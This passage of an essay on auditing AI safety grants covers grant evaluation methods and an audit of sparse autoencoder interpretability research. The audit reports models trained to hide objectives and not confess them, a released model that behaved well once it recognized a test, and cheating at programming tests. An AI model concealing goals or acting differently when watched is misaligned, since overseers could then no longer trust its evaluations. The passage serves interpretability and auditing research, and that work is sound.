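The developer's minutes are fairly good evidence that the invented grant contributed to the new audit policy, unless the managers cited the tool only to justify a decision they had already made. Cook's objection is weaker here than it would be for a job-training program, because the managers recorded their reasons, which trainees' employers usually don't do.

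The evidence can't show how many more hidden objectives auditors will find or how much less harm the released models will do, because nobody can calculate an average effect from one developer and one change of policy. A comparison is possible at an earlier link, though, because the evaluator can assign the tool by audit rather than by developer. White and Phillips's test is about the number of units, and this grant has only one at link 5 but potentially dozens at link 4.

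In this experiment, an outsider would plant objectives in 84 models and randomly choose 42 for audits with the tool. For both groups, the evaluator would also follow Cook's advice and record how long each audit took, which faults the auditors followed up and whether they finished. If the tool found no more objectives than other methods, these records might show that it had used up the auditors' time. The result would apply only to planted objectives and to auditors like those in the study.

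Whether another funder would have paid is a separate question, which the evaluator could answer fairly well without a control group by using the other foundation's dated decision. A single case can therefore sometimes provide evidence about the counterfactual. But the evaluator was lucky, because a foundation that learns a project has already been funded seldom records what it would have done.

### Comparing applicants near the funding line

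A single grant can't have a control group, but a funder can compare many funded applicants with rejected ones. Comparing all of them would be misleading because the funded applicants were probably better to begin with. Applicants who scored just above the funding line should differ little in quality from those who scored just below it, so the funder can compare those two groups instead. Researchers call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

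In a 2011 study, the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared applicants with scores near the funding line for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health, using applications from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. They thought the effect was small because researchers who lost one grant found money elsewhere. If they are right, an evaluator who traced each paper back to its grant would have found a real contribution almost every time and greatly overestimated how much the money changed.

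Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt found a much larger gap in a 2018 study of Dutch grants for recent PhD graduates. Over the next eight years, applicants just above the funding line received more than twice as much further research funding as those just below it, a difference of about €180,000. Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners had achieved more with the first grant. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for other grants less often. The gap is an example of the *Matthew effect*, in which early success brings further success.

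The two studies measured different outcomes, so their results don't conflict. They suggest that replacement funding could be common for established researchers and less common for newcomers. An alignment funder can't assume that either result applies to its own field, which has far fewer funders than American medicine. It could begin to find out by recording every applicant's score and asking rejected applicants, two years later, whether they did the work and who paid for it.

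A lottery gives stronger evidence. Reviewers first accept the clearly good proposals and reject the clearly bad ones, then the funder draws lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy have all used lotteries for some decisions. If reviewers can't tell the borderline proposals apart, choosing among them at random sacrifices little quality. Comparing winners with losers also accounts for replacement funding. If half of the losers get the same money from another foundation and succeed, the difference between the groups will shrink, as it should when a funder wants to know what its own decision changed.

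### How many grants a funder would need

The number depends mainly on how much difference the money makes. In the table, a proposal succeeds if someone outside the project uses its results, except in the last row, where success means transforming the field. Half the proposals win the lottery. The calculation uses the standard formula, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none.

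| Success without this funder's money | Success with it | Proposals in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 46 |
| 20% | 40% | 164 |
| 20% | 30% | 588 |
| 1% | 5% | 570 |

A funder with 30 borderline proposals a year would need five and a half years to collect 164, and another two or three to see the results. Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding line typically requires at least three times as many cases as a lottery, or about 500 here. Several alignment funders could pool their proposals if they agreed on what counts as success.

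Cook notes that the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms is a convention. A funder might accept 25 percent, because wrongly continuing a grant program for a year is less serious than approving a useless drug. The second row would then require 82 proposals instead of 164.

A hits-based funder would learn little about its best grants from even a large lottery, because the lottery covers only borderline proposals, while the funder may expect most of its impact to come from a few that every reviewer wanted to support. The last row is also based on the assumption that funding makes a transformative success five times as likely. If funding only doubled the chance, the funder would need thousands of proposals.

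### Forecasting what a grant would change

In the summer of 2026, a forecasting company tried to estimate the counterfactual before anyone made the grants. Its AI system considered 18 AI safety proposals and forecast an outcome for each at three levels of funding: nothing, part of the request and the full request. Each outcome required an outside person or organization to stake something publicly on the project's new work by the end of 2028. The company excluded projects for which this kind of outcome made little sense. These are four of the results:

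| Proposal | Outcome | Full request | Chance with nothing | Chance with full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, a campaign group | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries outside the US back its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models | Two frontier developers or safety institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
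| AI Safety Camp, a research program | Recognized safety organizations adopt two of its projects | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Timaeus, a research group | Two unaffiliated safety organizations use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |

The forecast for "nothing" accounts for the possibility that other donors would step in, so it addresses the question that the contribution claim left open. The forecasts also separate the effect of a donation from what the donation reveals about the project. Projects that careful donors support are more likely to succeed partly because those donors choose good projects, and that part of the difference isn't an effect of the money.

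The gains can't rank the proposals because they measure different outcomes. Transluce and AI Safety Camp each gain ten percentage points, and Transluce asks for 39 times as much money, but its two official evaluations of frontier models might matter far more than AI Safety Camp's two adopted projects. The AI system searched the web but didn't contact the applicants. The company that makes the forecasting tool warned that the system's reasoning could contain errors, and it has an interest in the exercise looking useful.

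Checking the forecasts is the harder problem. Each project will receive only one amount of money, so at most 18 of the 54 probabilities can be compared with a result at the funding level they assumed. Nobody will observe the gain from funding for any single proposal. Across all 18 proposals, the average forecast chance of success rises from 33 percent with no funding to 47 percent with full funding. To check a difference of that size, funders would need a lottery with 192 proposals in each group.

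Such forecasts can replace a funder's unstated guess and help the funder decide which grants to examine more closely, but they aren't evidence of what happened. They are still useful to a later evaluator because they are dated. If the funder of the auditing tool had asked several forecasters at the start how likely another foundation was to pay for it, the evaluator would have had an estimate that nobody could have adjusted to suit the result, and she could have compared it with the other foundation's records.

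## Auditing one alignment agenda from its theory to a verdict

A language model turns text into *activations*, lists of numbers that pass from one layer of its network to the next. People can't read these lists directly, so researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. It is trained to reproduce the original list accurately with as few items as possible. Each item, called a *feature*, is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers label it by looking at the passages in which it is active. One dictionary for the small model Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 features for lists of 2,304 numbers, and only 80 to 320 features are active at a time.

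Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere hoped that developers could use these features to check a model before releasing it. To audit this agenda, an evaluator first has to assemble its theory from several documents and note the source of each claim.

| Link | Where the claim comes from | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models store concepts as directions, with few active at once | The "superposition hypothesis" behind the method | Mixed |
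| 2. Autoencoders recover most of these concepts | Proponents' early hopes for a complete decomposition | Contradicted for current versions |
| 3a. Features beat simpler tools on problems the auditor already has in mind | A prediction by Google DeepMind's researchers | Contradicted |
| 3b. Features reveal unexpected problems that simpler tools miss | Proponents on both sides of the later dispute | Mixed |
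| 4. Developers use features in audits before release | Partly inferred from the proponents' aims | Mixed |
| 5. The audits change release decisions | The evaluator's inference | Untested |

Link 3 needs two rows because detecting a known problem and discovering an unknown one turned out to be different tasks.

### Whether the method finds real concepts

Link 1 combines two claims. The first is that models represent at least some concepts as directions, and the evidence for this is good. For instance, Google DeepMind's researchers found a single direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. The second claim, that a whole activation is the sum of a few such concepts, is less certain. When researchers build larger autoencoders, they keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed, and some researchers doubt that a definite set of "true concepts" exists.

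To test link 2, researchers need to know the right answer in advance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four leading types of autoencoder on them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mostly those that occurred most often, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

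Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how readable the features are, and normal ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behavior, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. This is stronger evidence against the measures than against the features. In one version, the directions could still shift somewhat from their random starting points, so that version may have learned something real.

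The artificial data may also differ from what happens inside a language model. But even supporters of the method accept that current autoencoders reproduce activations poorly and that many features lack a clear meaning, so link 2 fails as the early proponents understood it.

### Features against simpler tools

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a prediction that seemed to follow from the theory. If features match real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should rely less on accidental patterns in its training data and therefore work better on unfamiliar data. They trained classifiers to detect prompts from users who want to do harm, using 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks.

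The competing method was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labeled examples and uses the whole activation. On the unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. No single feature could fit even the training data, and a combination of about 20 that did fit it was distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues suspected that their autoencoders had been trained on too little chat data, but training them further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

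Other comparisons had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that features sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that removing features seemed to be an efficient way to change a model's safety behavior, but ordinary steering did better in a fair comparison.

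Features have a better record of revealing things researchers weren't looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful prompts from the harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data and doubted that they would have caught the mistake with probes alone. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes simpler methods that find such flaws about as well.

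### From a planted objective to a real release

In an exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) says autoencoders have proved useful for extracting a hidden goal, among other things. It also criticizes the exercise because teams could search the model's training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who helped run the exercise, agrees that searching the data by meaning was a good alternative to the autoencoder. The exercise shows that auditors can find a planted objective, but it doesn't show that they need features to do it.

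In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. One of its guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58 percent with the best tool. That tool uses a second model to write many fragments of text and records how the audited model continues them, without looking inside the audited model.

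Autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. They did help on one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, raising the agent's successes from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but three other tools raised them to 14 or 15 on the same model.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a step that the original theory left out, which the Bangladesh nutrition study would term a missing link. An auditor has to turn features into the right hypothesis before they can help. On a model that cheated at programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems. These were a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A skilled person might make better use of the same clues, and faults that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

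The best-documented use in a real audit involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Anthropic used steering to weaken this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. According to Google DeepMind, autoencoders did no better than steering with a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

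The Sonnet audit is good evidence that looking inside a model can help auditors, but weak evidence that autoencoders in particular help. Developers report such work in *system cards*, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. An evaluator reading the cards from 2025 and 2026 should record which tool produced each finding, because "interpretability" may mean steering, a probe or a feature. Link 4 would become "supported" if the cards described several faults that auditors found with features and missed without them.

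The Sonnet case isn't evidence for link 5, because the researchers corrected a misleading measurement, which isn't the same as changing a release. To test the link, the evaluator would need a dated record of managers delaying or altering a release because of what they learned from a feature.

### What proponents reply

Marks disputes that the harmful-intent experiment tested autoencoders. He thinks even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the linear probe, because a classifier that relies on a few readable concepts won't necessarily generalize better. In his view, losing to a probe counts against interpretability in general more than against autoencoders.

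Marks sees most of the value of interpretability in overseeing a model's reasoning when nobody has data that isolates the problem. His team used features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, a misleading clue, without any examples labeled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive, but he still thinks few other methods could handle a harder problem of the same kind.

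A member of the DeepMind team answered that the harmful-intent result was only one of several reasons for losing confidence. Autoencoders had also failed on other tasks, their features had many known flaws, and most of their successes seemed contrived. If the method were as good as people had hoped, good uses should have been easier to find. This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how well the researchers chose their tasks, which Marks also disputes.

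*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by a researcher who works on circuit sparsity, defends the larger aim of understanding models completely and reports progress by a different approach. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues set most of a model's connections to zero as they train it, so each part connects to only a few others. According to the essay, researchers can then explain a behavior with half a dozen parts, where they would once have needed more than two dozen much larger ones. But these are new models built to be readable, so the result doesn't yet help anyone audit an existing one.

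*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases where interpretability has improved AI systems. None of its main examples involves an autoencoder, and most are about making models work better. They matter to a funder deciding whether to support interpretability in general, but they don't strengthen any link in the table.

### A wrong theory or poor execution?

The diagnosis begins at link 2, the first link to fail. The results on artificial data suggest that execution was at least part of the problem. When every feature was equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of the features, while the other three recovered almost none. All four types were tested on the same data, so the three failures aren't evidence that sparse features are impossible to recover. But researchers don't know how closely real activations resemble this easy case. The record does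 not yet show either theory failure or implementation failure for the goal of finding most of a model's concepts.

For known problems (link 3a), the evidence favors theory failure. A team that had worked extensively on autoencoders tested the prediction fairly and tried a plausible fix, but the autoencoders still did worse than a tool that requires far fewer resources. Marks's objection supports this diagnosis, because if even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten that tool, building a better one is unlikely to help.

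It is too early to judge discovery (link 3b). Simpler tools have performed better so far, but nobody has tested how much a better autoencoder or a more skillful auditor would improve the results.

The agenda also had a measurement problem. Google DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, and an earlier update gives the team's two main goals as applying them to larger models and studying their basic science. The researchers mostly measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce an activation. They later called this a significant tactical error, because nobody knew how accurate the reproduction had to be for the features to be useful. Their theory-in-use was that better reproduction would eventually improve safety, and for months they collected no evidence that could have contradicted it.

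The team responded with "pragmatic interpretability". A project starts from a goal that matters for safety and a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that should indicate progress toward that goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first. If they are exploring without a proxy task, they stop after a fixed period, often two weeks, and look for one. The Shallow Review estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers do this kind of work. The team still uses autoencoders for exploration but now gives less priority to research on improving them.

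Two results would change the diagnosis. If a new autoencoder recovered most features in realistic artificial data and clearly beat the partly random versions on real models, but still didn't help auditors find more faults than other tools do, that would be theory failure for the agenda as a whole. The other result would be a gain of 15 points on the hardest models in AuditBench, where the average success rate is 22 percent and no tool beats ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a similar gain followed on faults that arose by accident, it would show that the earlier autoencoders weren't good enough. The evaluator should count these results by behavior, since 16 runs on one model are not independent tests.

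Until then, a funder has little reason to support work that promises only to reproduce activations more accurately. The funder could still support a project that uses features for discovery, if the project includes a blind comparison with the best simple tools.

### Organizing an audit

The funder and the grantee should agree on tests and stopping rules before the work starts. For an autoencoder grant in early 2024, they might have written: "By month 6, a classifier built from features will score within 0.01 of a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. If it doesn't, the team may spend three months on one named repair. If the gap remains, work on classifiers will stop." This rule would have ended the work on classifiers but allowed the search for unexpected problems to continue.

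They should also agree on who builds the rival tool, since a grantee has little reason to make it strong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that several early successes each rested on a single example and that their comparisons varied in rigor. The evaluator should also keep a few test models unpublished, because the AuditBench models are public and researchers could tune a tool to them.

An outside evaluator may notice gaps that insiders have stopped seeing. *EIS XIII* (2024), a critical review of Anthropic's autoencoder research, objected that the company had not shown the method to be competitive for finding and fixing faults. Google DeepMind's researchers did not publish their own tests of this kind until the following year. But insiders know where the problems are, and their evidence is especially credible when it goes against their interests. Marks, who defends interpretability,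 also coauthored AuditBench. A good arrangement is for an outsider to lead the audit and for one supporter and one critic of the agenda to review the draft. The funder should pay all three the same amount whatever the verdict.

Every assumption in the audit needs a date, the name of the model it was tested on, and an event that would require a new test. Anthropic's alignment tests became misleading when a new model learned to recognize them. An entry such as "models behave the same in tests as in use; recheck with every new model" would have warned evaluators not to rely on earlier results. Much of the evidence against autoencoders comes from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so those verdicts need dates too.

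Finally, the funder has to make it safe for grantees to report honestly. When Google DeepMind's team explained its change of course, one reader thanked the lead author and wrote, "Most people pivot quietly." To encourage grantees to be as open, the funder can promise in writing that a negative result on an agreed test won't count against the team. The evaluator can keep interview notes confidential, let the grantee attach a reply to the report, and publish conclusions about the idea without rating individual researchers. This protection shouldn't extend to a team that hides a failed test.

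### How an audit can distort research

Once applicants know that funders want a theory of change, they will learn to write one. A language model can produce a neat chain of six links in a minute, whether or not anyone on the team believes it. The evaluator should therefore give no credit for a well-written chain and instead check whether the budget and first months of work follow it. Applicants should also be free to write "we don't know" beside a link, and the evaluator should be more suspicious when they express equal confidence in every step than when they admit a gap.

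Grantees may also try to pass the test rather than solve the problem. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. The evaluator can reduce this risk by changing some of the test cases at each review and asking the grantee how someone could pass the test without solving the problem.

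Audits may also push funders toward agendas with short, checkable causal chains. Suppose one kind of grant has a 50 percent chance of producing one unit of benefit, and another has a 5 percent chance of producing ten. Their expected value is the same, but among 20 grants of each kind, an auditor would typically find ten successes of the first kind and one of the second. A funder that rewarded the success rate would soon stop making the second kind of grant.

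One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that thinking in theories of change steers researchers away from major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would change the world, let alone within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that when researchers must compete with simple tools on practical tasks, projects survive by winning those contests rather than by producing understanding. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Google DeepMind's researchers disagree among themselves about how much open-ended work the field needs, but they accept that some people should do it and think too many currently do.

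The objection is strong against requiring every grantee to trace a path to the final impact, but much weaker against testing the early links. Even *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* calls for strict tests of understanding, such as whether a researcher's explanation of a feature can replace the feature without making the model worse. A funder can judge exploratory grants by tests like these and postpone questions about developers and releases. It should also set aside a fixed share of its budget for such grants before it sees any audit results, so that they don't have to compete with projects that are easier to check.

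### The hours, and which grants to audit

A full audit of one agenda or large grant takes much longer than the few hours per grant in Sempere's 2022 experiment. The following budget is a guess, not a measurement:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct the theory and have the grantee correct it | 15 |
| Agree on tests and stopping rules | 10 |
| Collect and grade the evidence on each link | 40 |
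| Interview about eight people | 15 |
| Independently check one important result | 25 |
| Write the report, receive replies and revise it | 15 |
| **Total** | **120** |

At $100 an hour, the audit would cost $12,000. For a $600,000 renewal, it would pay for itself if it had more than a 2 percent chance of stopping a grant that would have achieved nothing. For a $40,000 grant, that chance would have to exceed 30 percent, which is seldom realistic.

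Full audits make most sense for large renewals when the funder is undecided and a test could finish in time to affect the decision. They also suit agendas that several funders support, because the funders can share one audit. The SAE agenda would have been a good candidate in 2024, because dozens of researchers were working on it, its theory was disputed and cheap tests were available. For most other grants, six hours should be enough to write down the chain, find its weakest link and check whether the grantee did the planned work.

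A funder with 100 grants could audit five fully and give the other 95 the short version. This would take about 1,170 hours a year, or two-thirds of one person's time. The funder should choose one of the five at random from the grants that would otherwise get only a short review, and give it both reviews. Comparing the two each year would give the funder some idea of how much the short version misses.
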